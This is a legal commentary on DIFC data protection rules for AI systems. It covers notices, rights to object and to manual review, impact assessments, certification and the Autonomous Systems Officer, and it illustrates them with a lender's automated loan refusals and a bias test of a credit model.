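Article 34(3) lets a Controller refuse an objection if it warned the person clearly enough when it collected the data. Article 29(1)(h)(ix) requires this warning when the Controller intends to process data in a way that will restrict or prevent rectification, erasure or objection. The Controller must explain the expected effect on these rights and "satisfy itself" that the person understands and acknowledges it. A separate statement that the person has to confirm would be a much safer way to do this than a link to a long privacy policy.

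Suppose a bank trains a model on loan applications and can't remove one person's influence without retraining it. If the bank's notice was explicit, clear and prominent, and expressly stated that the bank could not implement an objection, the bank may continue processing the data "in the same manner". It may not use the notice to justify a new kind of processing.

Article 34(3) depends on what the notice stated and does not expressly require that the objection actually be impossible to implement, whereas Article 33(4), the parallel rule for rectification and erasure, applies only when these are "not feasible for technical reasons". A firm could therefore be tempted to state in its notice that every objection is impossible to implement. But a false notice would breach the duty of transparency, and Regulation 6.2.2 specifically mentions Article 29(1)(h)(ix) in its rule on misleading notices.

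The route is also limited to data that the Controller collected from the data subject, so a bank cannot use it for records from a credit bureau. It should not defeat an objection to direct marketing either, because Article 34(2) mentions it only for objections under Article 34(1)(a), and the guidance states that people can always object to marketing. For erasure, Article 33(4) does not protect a firm that processed the data unlawfully or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn.

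A notice under Article 29(1)(h)(ix) cannot remove the right to object to an automated decision under Article 38, because the provision names only Articles 33 and 34. Article 34(3) refers to an objection "to the Processing", whereas Article 38 covers an objection to a decision and has its own exceptions. It would also make little sense for the Law to require manual review even when someone has explicitly consented to an automated decision, yet let a firm avoid that review by declaring it impossible.

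The rights that a notice must list under Article 29(1)(h)(ii) do not expressly include the right to manual review, and Article 34(4) requires prominent notice only of the rights in Article 34(1). Article 29(1)(h)(vi) does require a Controller to disclose any automated decision-making, including Profiling, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the possible outcomes. A Controller that disclosed all this but did not mention manual review would struggle to show that its notice was fair.

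Article 30 requires a firm to give people similar information when it gets their data from another source. The firm must do so within a month, or earlier if it contacts the person or discloses the data before then. Under Article 31, notices are normally in writing, and the firm can direct people to a public policy if it is clear and easy to find.

### What Regulation 10 adds

Regulation 10.2.2 applies where someone uses "an application or website service" that employs a System to process personal data. It places its duties on "a Deployer or an Operator" without dividing them between the two, so a bank and its vendor should agree in their contract who will perform each duty.

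| Regulation | What the Deployer or Operator must provide | When or to whom | May it redact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2.2(a) | An alert to any processing that humans do not initiate, control or direct, and its effect on people's rights | Users, on first use | No |
| 10.2.2(b) | A plain description of purposes, limits on self-defined purposes, outputs and their use, safeguards, and the codes or principles behind the design | Users, in the same notice | No |
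| 10.2.2(c) | Evidence that the System meets any audit and certification requirements | Any affected party, on request | Yes |
| 10.2.2(d) | Evidence of algorithms that call for human intervention when processing may be unfair or discriminatory, with a risk and impact assessment | Any affected party, on request | Yes |
| 10.2.2(e) and (f) | The same kind of evidence for access by government authorities and for breaches of the digital marketing rules | Any relevant party, on request | Yes |
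| 10.2.2(g) | A register of uses, including their necessity and proportionality, third parties, and how people can exercise their rights | Any relevant party, on request | No |

The notice goes to "users", who are not always the people the System evaluates. Someone who applies for a loan on a website uses the service and should get the notice. If the applicant instead applies on paper and a bank employee enters the details into a scoring tool, the employee is the user, and the applicant must rely on Articles 29 and 30. DIFC's guidance on Regulation 10.2.2(a) suggests a broader aim of giving people whom AI may affect enough information to judge the risks and decide whether to object.

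Human review under Article 38 starts when a person complains about a decision. Under Regulation 10.2.2(d), an algorithm should trigger human intervention when the System may be about to treat someone unfairly. A firm must provide evidence of "any" such algorithm, so it could argue that if it has none, it has nothing to provide. That argument is risky because the Regulation lists the evidence among actions that "must be undertaken", and the firm would also have to produce a risk and impact assessment that might show why it needed such an algorithm.

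A Deployer or Operator may redact or summarise the evidence, but only to the minimum extent necessary to protect its intellectual property or comply with legal restrictions. It must give the Commissioner the full version on request and make any changes to the redactions that the Commissioner requires. The permission does not cover the register, so a firm should keep trade secrets out of it. Regulation 10.2.2 sets no deadline for answering requests and doesn't define "affected" or "relevant" parties. Regulation 1.1.3 gives such uncapitalised words their natural meaning, so a rejected applicant is surely an affected party.

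Regulation 10.3.5 lets data subjects file a complaint "challenging the outcome" of a System's processing, even if the System did not decide alone or the consequences were not serious. It refers them to Part 9 of the Law, which contains the complaint procedure, and Part 10, which deals with exemptions. Under Regulation 6.1.1, a complaint must set out facts that the person believes amount to a contravention of the Law, so Regulation 10.3.5 probably does not let people appeal an output on the merits just because it disappoints them.

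The June 2026 proposals would change the notice but not the basic scheme. Hadef & Partners reports that firms could cite "policy frameworks", a broader term than "principles", when describing how they designed a System. If no suitable code, certification or framework yet exists, a new Regulation 10.2.2(b)(vi) would require the notice to describe the firm's data protection by design under Article 14(3). In those cases, the Commissioner and any relevant advisory body could ask for an impact assessment or convene a body to review the System. New guidance would also require notices for physical devices to be accessible through a common means of interaction, such as a voice assistant, so a hotel robot might have to provide its notice to guests aloud.

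### Solely automated and autonomous are different tests

A decision can be solely automated even though the software has no autonomy, and an autonomous System can merely advise a human. In this table, a learning model is one that has learned its rules from data, and the human advised by a tool makes a real decision:

| Arrangement | Article 38(1) | Regulation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed scorecard rejects applicants alone | Yes, if the consequences are serious | No |
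| A learning model rejects applicants alone | Yes, if the consequences are serious | Yes |
| A learning model advises a human who decides | No | Yes |
| A fixed scorecard advises a human who decides | No | No |

The first row follows DIFC's guidance that "purely automated systems" are outside Regulation 10. If a fixed scorecard rejects an applicant, they can demand a manual review but have no right to the evidence or register under Regulation 10.2.2. If a learning model advises a loan officer, the applicant can ask for the evidence and the register but can't use Article 38 to demand another review.

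The ordinary rules on fairness, accuracy and notice apply in all four cases. The duty in Article 29(1)(h)(vi) may also be broader than Article 38, because it covers "automated decision-making, including Profiling" without the word "solely". So a lender whose model only advises staff should probably still explain the scoring to applicants.

### A refused loan

Suppose a DIFC lender offers personal loans through its website. A machine learning model estimates each applicant's chance of default, and the website automatically refuses anyone above 6%. The model estimates one applicant's chance at 9%, and the website refuses her within seconds.

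The lender should have told her about the automated decision when it collected her details. A useful notice would explain that the model uses income, existing debts and repayment history, that a high estimated risk leads to refusal, and that she can ask for a manual review. The notice under Regulation 10.2.2, given when she first uses the System, must also describe the System's purposes, output and safeguards. If the lender obtains her repayment history from a credit bureau, it must also give her the information required by Article 30.

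She objects to the refusal. No human took part in it, and losing access to credit is probably "seriously impactful". The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, which supports her case.

The lender replies that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract. It has to assess credit risk before it lends, but that doesn't mean it has to do so without a human. A lender that receives thousands of applications a day and promises instant answers has a reasonable argument for full automation, while one that receives twenty could have an employee look at each score. The applicant might add that a refusal can't be necessary for a contract that is never made, but this is a weaker point, because the lender has to decide before anyone knows whether there will be a contract.

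The dispute may make little practical difference. If the exception does not apply, she can require a manual review under Article 38(1). If it does, the lender may rely on it only if a manual review is available under Article 38(5). A notice that objections are impossible would not change either result.

An objection under Article 34 would probably not help her with the refusal, because the lender processed her application to take steps she requested before entering into a contract. If the lender also keeps her data to train its next model and relies on legitimate interests to do so, she can object to the training. A sufficiently clear notice under Article 29(1)(h)(ix) could allow the lender to continue the training despite her objection.

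Article 38 does not specify who must carry out the review or how. Running the model again would not be a manual review, and a review by an employee without authority to change the result would be little better. A competent reviewer would compare the model's inputs with the applicant's documents. If the reviewer finds that the credit bureau recorded a repaid loan as outstanding, and the corrected data give a risk of 4%, the lender should correct its record and reconsider the refusal. According to DIFC's 2022 guidance, it should respond within a month and free of charge, subject to other conditions in the Law. Article 39 forbids the lender from punishing her for objecting, for example by offering the loan at a higher rate.

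She can also ask for the bias assessment and evidence of any algorithm that should have triggered human intervention. The lender may withhold the model's weights as intellectual property, but it can't withhold everything on that ground.

If the lender refuses to review the decision, she can complain to the Commissioner. She must give her name and address, identify the lender, describe the facts in detail and say what remedy she wants. According to DIFC's FAQs, the Commissioner may decline to investigate if she has not tried a better way of dealing with the matter, so she should normally ask the lender for a review first. The Commissioner may mediate, and closes most investigations within six months. Most settlements involve an apology, a release of information or something similar, though the Commissioner can also direct the lender to act. She can also go directly to the DIFC Courts for compensation.

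A loan applicant's complaint is harder if the reviewer examined her file properly and still refused the loan. She would then have to link the refusal to a breach, such as inaccurate data, unfair bias or a misleading notice. The evidence under Regulation 10.2.2(d) could help her find one, but the lender initially decides how much of it to redact, and she may need the Commissioner to obtain the rest.

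## High-risk use: impact assessment, certification and the Autonomous Systems Officer

Whether a System is high-risk in DIFC depends on how it processes personal data. Schedule 1 of the Law sets four tests for High Risk Processing Activities, and processing that meets any one of them qualifies:

| Test | What it covers | Example | Does Regulation 10.3.3 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | New or different technologies or methods that materially increase the risk to people's security or rights, or make those rights harder to exercise | A lender replaces a fixed scorecard with a learning model that its staff cannot fully explain | Yes |
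| (b) | A considerable amount of personal data, where a high risk is likely | A lender stores the bank statements of 200,000 customers | Not on this test alone |
| (c) | Systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A lender scores every applicant and refuses some automatically | Not on this test alone |
| (d) | A material amount of special category data, such as health data | An insurer analyses its policyholders' medical records | Not on this test alone |

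Article 20 requires an impact assessment before any processing that meets any of the four tests begins. If the processing is systematic or regular, Article 16(2)(b) also requires the Controller or Processor to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors compliance independently and reports to senior management. Where a Controller must appoint an officer, Article 19 requires the officer to send the Commissioner an annual assessment that indicates whether the Controller plans high-risk processing in the coming year. A firm with fewer than 50 employees loses its exemption from keeping processing records if it carries out high-risk processing.

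Regulation 10.3.3, which demands certification and an Autonomous Systems Officer, refers only to "sub-clause (a)" of the definition.

### Profiling that meets only test (c)

A lender might have scored applicants for fifteen years with the same model, trained on past loans. It evaluates every applicant and refuses some automatically, so it meets test (c). It probably doesn't meet test (a), because it has not adopted anything new. It needs an impact assessment and a data protection officer but, on the wording of Regulation 10.3.3, no certificate and no Autonomous Systems Officer. A competitor that introduces a newer model for the same decisions may need both.

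The strictest rules depend on whether a model is new, even though an old one can lead to just as many unfair refusals. The best defence of this approach is that firms and regulators know more about how old methods fail. Applicants can also demand a manual review under Article 38, whichever model the lender uses.

Commentators disagree about the scope of the rule. Clyde & Co links it to new technology that materially increases risk. *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026), a guide from the compliance software company Vanta, treats all four tests as triggers for certification and gives credit scoring, employee monitoring and automated hiring as examples. The official guidance gives Malik's reading some support because it refers to High Risk Processing Activities without limiting them to test (a). But Clyde & Co's reading is better, because guidance cannot override the wording of a Regulation.

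Regulation 10.3.2(b) may also make certification compulsory. It requires every System in commercial use to comply with "any other applicable audit and certification requirements" that the Commissioner establishes. If the Commissioner's requirements cover all four tests, the fifteen-year-old model may need a certificate after all, though still not an Autonomous Systems Officer. However, the guidance links Regulation 10.3.2 to general requirements for all Systems and Regulation 10.3.3 to the special requirements for high-risk use. A firm that wants to rely on the gap should ask the Commissioner first, as Article 21(3) allows.

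Few recent learning models will fall outside test (a). It covers "different" technologies as well as new ones, so a method can qualify even if other lenders have used it for years. It also covers technology that makes rights harder to exercise, and a lender that warns applicants under Article 29(1)(h)(ix) that it can't remove their data from a trained model has nearly conceded that its model does this. The Law does not specify when a technology stops being new, and Regulation 10.3.3 restricts continued use, so a firm can't safely assume that its System no longer meets test (a) once staff are used to it.

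### The impact assessment

The Controller must carry out the assessment, and under the deeming rule this includes a Deployer. Article 20(11) obliges a Processor to supply information the Controller reasonably requests, so a bank can require its vendor to explain how a model works. A data protection officer, if the firm has one, oversees the assessment. A DIFC subsidiary can rely on an assessment by another group company if the processing is substantially the same and the assessment is still accurate.

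Under Article 20(6), an assessment must contain at least:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. the lawful basis, with an explanation of why people's interests do not override the firm's if it relies on legitimate interests, or of how it will handle withdrawals if it relies on consent;
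4. an assessment of the risks to data subjects' rights; and
5. the measures that will address those risks.

Article 20(8) adds a duty to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", while allowing for commercial interests and security. For example, a lender could ask a consumer group about the model's planned inputs without showing the group the model.

Article 20(10) requires the Controller to check, regularly "or" when the risk changes, that the processing still matches the assessment. A firm that retrains its model in March and waits for a scheduled review in December would find it hard to defend the delay, even though the "or" could be read as offering a choice between the two.

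If the risks remain "particularly high" despite the planned measures, the Controller must consult the Commissioner under Article 21. The Commissioner should reply within four weeks, and can extend this by up to four more if the processing is particularly complex. These periods are targets, since the Commissioner need only "endeavour" to meet the first, and Article 21 does not treat a failure to reply as approval. If the Commissioner finds the processing unlawful, the Controller must stop it immediately unless told otherwise. A Controller that fails to consult when required may face a heavier penalty.

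Article 21(3) lets a Controller start processing before the consultation ends if there is too little time to finish it and a pressing business need, provided this is unlikely to override people's vital interests. The Controller remains liable for any breach in the meantime. Regulation 10.3.3 has no such exception, so the certificate is required even in urgent cases.

Waystone's guide treats an impact assessment as mandatory for AI in general. That goes further than Article 20, under which an assessment is optional for processing that meets none of the four tests. But many low-risk Systems need a different assessment, under Regulation 10.2.2(d):

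| | Article 20 | Regulation 10.2.2(d) |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before High Risk Processing Activities begin | When an application or website service uses a System |
| Who prepares it | The Controller | The Deployer or Operator |
| Subject | Risks to data subjects' rights, necessity, lawful basis and safeguards | The risk of unjust bias or High Risk Processing |
| Who can request it | The Commissioner | Any affected party, subject to limited redactions |

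The assessment under Regulation 10.2.2(d) must consider whether the System may end up doing high-risk processing, so it can also serve as a screening step. If the System may do such processing, the firm also needs the Article 20 assessment. The firm can prepare both together but should keep the part on bias separate, so that it can give that part to an applicant without disclosing the rest.

### A lender's new model

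Suppose the DIFC lender from the refused-loan example is still planning to replace a fixed scorecard with a learning model. The plan meets test (c), because the website will refuse applicants automatically. It probably also meets test (a), because a learning model is a different method whose mistakes are harder to detect. The lender must therefore do the impact assessment before launch. It also needs a data protection officer, because it will process applications regularly.

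The assessment first describes the model's inputs and purpose. To judge necessity, the lender compares the model with the scorecard on past borrowers who repaid their loans. The scorecard would have refused 12% of the men and 12% of the women. The model would have refused 7% of the men and 13% of the women. If half the borrowers were women, the model would wrongly refuse fewer borrowers overall (10%), but more women than the scorecard did.

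If the lender relies on legitimate interests to train the model on old customers' records, it has to justify the training and the scoring separately in the assessment.

The lender then looks for the cause of the gap and finds that the model penalises career breaks. Without that input, the model would refuse 8% of the men and 9% of the women. The lender also plans a manual check of refusals close to the 6% threshold. Some risk remains, but probably not a "particularly high" one, so the lender can go ahead without consulting the Commissioner. If it had failed to find the cause and still wanted to launch, it should have consulted. The Commissioner should answer a request made on 1 March 2027 by 29 March, or by 26 April with the full extension.

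Testing for ethnic bias would be more complicated, because it uses special category data and, on a large enough scale, could itself meet test (d). The impact assessment should therefore cover this testing, but the complications are a poor reason to avoid it.

Finally, the lender should set a review date and repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the model. It would still need to satisfy Regulation 10.3.3 before launch, because an impact assessment does not replace certification.

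### The four conditions for high-risk Systems

Regulation 10.3.3 forbids anyone to use, operate or provide a System commercially for processing under test (a) unless four conditions hold:

- the Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for high-risk Systems;
- the System complies with all of them;
- the System processes personal data solely for purposes that humans have defined or approved; and
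- the Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer.

The condition on purposes bars a System from defining its own purposes, but the term "human-approved" allows it to propose them. Software that detects a new fraud pattern could propose a check for it, as long as a person approves the new purpose before the System processes data for that purpose.

The officer must have "the same or substantially similar" competencies, status, role and tasks as a data protection officer under Articles 17 and 18. In practice, the lender's officer needs to know the Law, have access to the model's records, report directly to senior management and be able to object to a launch without permission from the team that built the model. Malik says that the data protection officer can hold both posts. Article 17(4) supports this by allowing the officer other roles. Article 18(1)(c) forbids only roles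 that create a conflict of interest or prevent the officer from doing the job, so a head of lending whose bonus depends on approving more loans would be a bad choice.

The two posts differ in some details. A firm needs a data protection officer only if its high-risk processing is systematic or regular, but it needs an Autonomous Systems Officer even for a single use under test (a). Article 16(7) generally requires a data protection officer to live in the UAE. Regulation 10.3.3 refers only to Articles 17 and 18, so the residence requirement does not seem to apply to the Autonomous Systems Officer.

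The words "Deployer or Operator" suggest that one appointment is enough when a vendor runs the System for a bank. The bank would still be unwise to rely on the vendor's officer, who may know nothing about how the bank's staff use the scores. The bank would remain liable as Controller if that officer missed something.

### The certification framework

When Regulation 10 came into force in September 2023, the certification requirements did not exist. According to the guidance, nobody could use a System for High Risk Processing Activities until the Commissioner had issued the requirements. For processing under test (a), the wording of the Regulation leads to the same result. DIFC's July 2024 submission to the Global Privacy Assembly said that its advisory committee was still establishing the certification process. The ban on commercial use was therefore complete for about a year.

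The Commissioner published the "Accreditation and Certification Framework for Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems" in September 2024, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024* (2024). Part 1 explains how an organisation applies to become an Accredited Certification Body and which criteria the Commissioner uses. Part 2 explains how these bodies certify Systems for high-risk processing. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, an AI-generated summary, also mentions audit criteria for Systems and programme requirements with principles for Deployers, Operators and Providers.

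Article 51 sets the statutory rules on accreditation. A body must show that it is independent and expert, has procedures for handling complaints and withdrawing certificates, and has no conflict of interest. Accreditation lasts up to five years. Under Article 50, a certificate lasts up to three years, and the Commissioner must keep a public register of approved bodies and schemes. A certified firm remains responsible for compliance, so a certified lender can still lose a claim for unfair processing.

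In November 2025, Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* described White Label Consultancy as the only external body DIFC had approved to issue certificates. The word "external" may imply that the Commissioner's office could also certify Systems. Article 50(3) permits this if the Commissioner sets up a scheme. By September 2026 there was at least one more body, Middle East Privacy, which Malik describes as accredited.

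Middle East Privacy also provides outsourced Autonomous Systems Officers. If it certified a System that its own officer oversaw, it would be assessing its own work, which seems unlikely to satisfy the conflict-of-interest rule in Article 51(2)(e). It can avoid the problem by leaving those clients to another certification body, but this is difficult because there are so few.

According to Waystone's guide, DIFC planned to begin enforcing Regulation 10 early in 2026, and Malik dates full enforcement to January of that year. The Regulation still applied before then, so a firm that used an uncertified high-risk System in 2025 was in breach even if the Commissioner chose not to act, and someone harmed by it could still seek compensation. Firms can prepare in the Regulation 10 Accelerator, a sandbox where, according to Waystone, DIFC lets them test Systems against the Law. Regulation 10.3.3 contains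 no exemption for Systems in the sandbox.

The requirements may still change. In January 2026, Mayer Brown expected further guidance from the Commissioner on high-risk AI. The 2023 guidance also promised general certification requirements for all Systems under Regulation 10.3.2(b), but the 2024 framework covers high-risk use and does not seem to provide them.

### Can voluntary certification be compulsory?

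Under Article 50(1), participation in a certification scheme "shall be voluntary", but Regulation 10.3.3 makes certification a condition of using some Systems. If these provisions conflict, the Article prevails and the lender could lawfully launch without a certificate.

DIFC could argue, not very convincingly, that certification is voluntary because nobody has to use a high-risk System, and a lender can keep its scorecard or have employees decide. But a lender that does use such a System still needs certification, just as people who drive need a licence even though they could walk.

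A better reply is that Article 50(4) refers to the certification "of a Controller or Processor", while Regulation 10.3.3 concerns a System. On this view, Article 50 gives firms an optional way to demonstrate compliance, and the Board used its general power in Article 53 to create a separate condition for dangerous technology.

If DIFC's distinction puts System certification outside Article 50, the three-year limit and the public register apply to it only if the framework repeats them. The framework borrows the idea of accredited certification bodies from Articles 50 and 51, which makes it harder to claim that those Articles are irrelevant. Article 50(1) also covers schemes for demonstrating compliance with "this Law", a phrase that includes Regulation 10. A court could accept DIFC's distinction only by reading "voluntary" narrowly.

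### Can guidance set binding requirements?

According to the 2023 guidance, the Commissioner would set the certification requirements "in future guidance". The Law defines guidance as non-binding, so a firm might argue that ignoring the framework does not break the law.

The duty comes from Regulation 10.3.3(b), which the Board made and which is binding, and the framework only supplies its content. Similarly, when a statute requires drivers to obey road signs, a driver who ignores a speed limit sign breaks the statute, even though the sign is not legislation. Article 46(1) also allows a Regulation to give the Commissioner powers, and the power to establish requirements appears to be one of them.

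This answers the simple version of the objection but leaves a procedural problem. If the Commissioner can set and change mandatory requirements through guidance, firms lose the Board's approval of the text and the chance to comment that Article 53 normally gives them.

DIFC has a stronger legal basis for Part 1 of the framework than for Part 2. Article 51(2)(f) lets the Commissioner approve criteria for accrediting certification bodies "via Regulations or otherwise", so those criteria need not be in a Regulation. The Law has no equivalent wording for the requirements a System must meet. The Board could remove most of the doubt by issuing Part 2 as a standard and incorporating it under Article 53(3). Until then, a firm that refuses to comply is relying on an untested argument, and if that argument fails, the firm will have been using its System unlawfully.

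### Outside certificates and a more expert officer

Regulation 11, which DIFC proposed in June 2026, would allow the Commissioner to recognise accreditation and certification frameworks. Hadef & Partners expects this to let DIFC accept some outside schemes as equivalent, so that a firm with a robust certificate from one of them would not have to start certification again.

DIFC has already planned something similar for data transfers. According to *Global CBPR Forum Endorses DIFC for Recognition as an Associate Member*, a press release published by Al Bawaba, the Commissioner will adopt the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, an international privacy certification scheme, under Article 50(5). That paragraph only requires the Commissioner to keep a register of approved bodies and schemes, which is a weak basis for recognising a foreign scheme. Regulation 11 would provide an express power to do so.

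ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is an obvious candidate for recognition. DIFC itself obtained this certification in November 2026 and announced that it was the first financial centre to do so (Emirates 24|7, *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance*, 2026). But Malik points out that the standard certifies an organisation's management system, whereas DIFC certifies each AI system. The lender could have excellent procedures and still launch a model that refuses too many women. If the Commissioner recognises the standard, it would make sense to accept certification as evidence of good governance but still require a test of the model.

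The proposals would also raise the requirements for the Autonomous Systems Officer, who would need regulatory, technical and organisational expertise in system governance and certification, in addition to the competencies of a data protection officer. Hadef & Partners warns firms not to assume that their existing data protection officer will qualify. A privacy lawyer who can't tell whether a bias test was sound would probably need training or help from a technical colleague to take the post.

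Under a revised Regulation 10.3.4, a firm that does not need an Autonomous Systems Officer would still have to assign responsibility for these duties internally, as Article 16(4) already requires of firms without a data protection officer. The lender with the fifteen-year-old model would then have to put someone in charge of a System that Regulation 10.3.3 does not cover.
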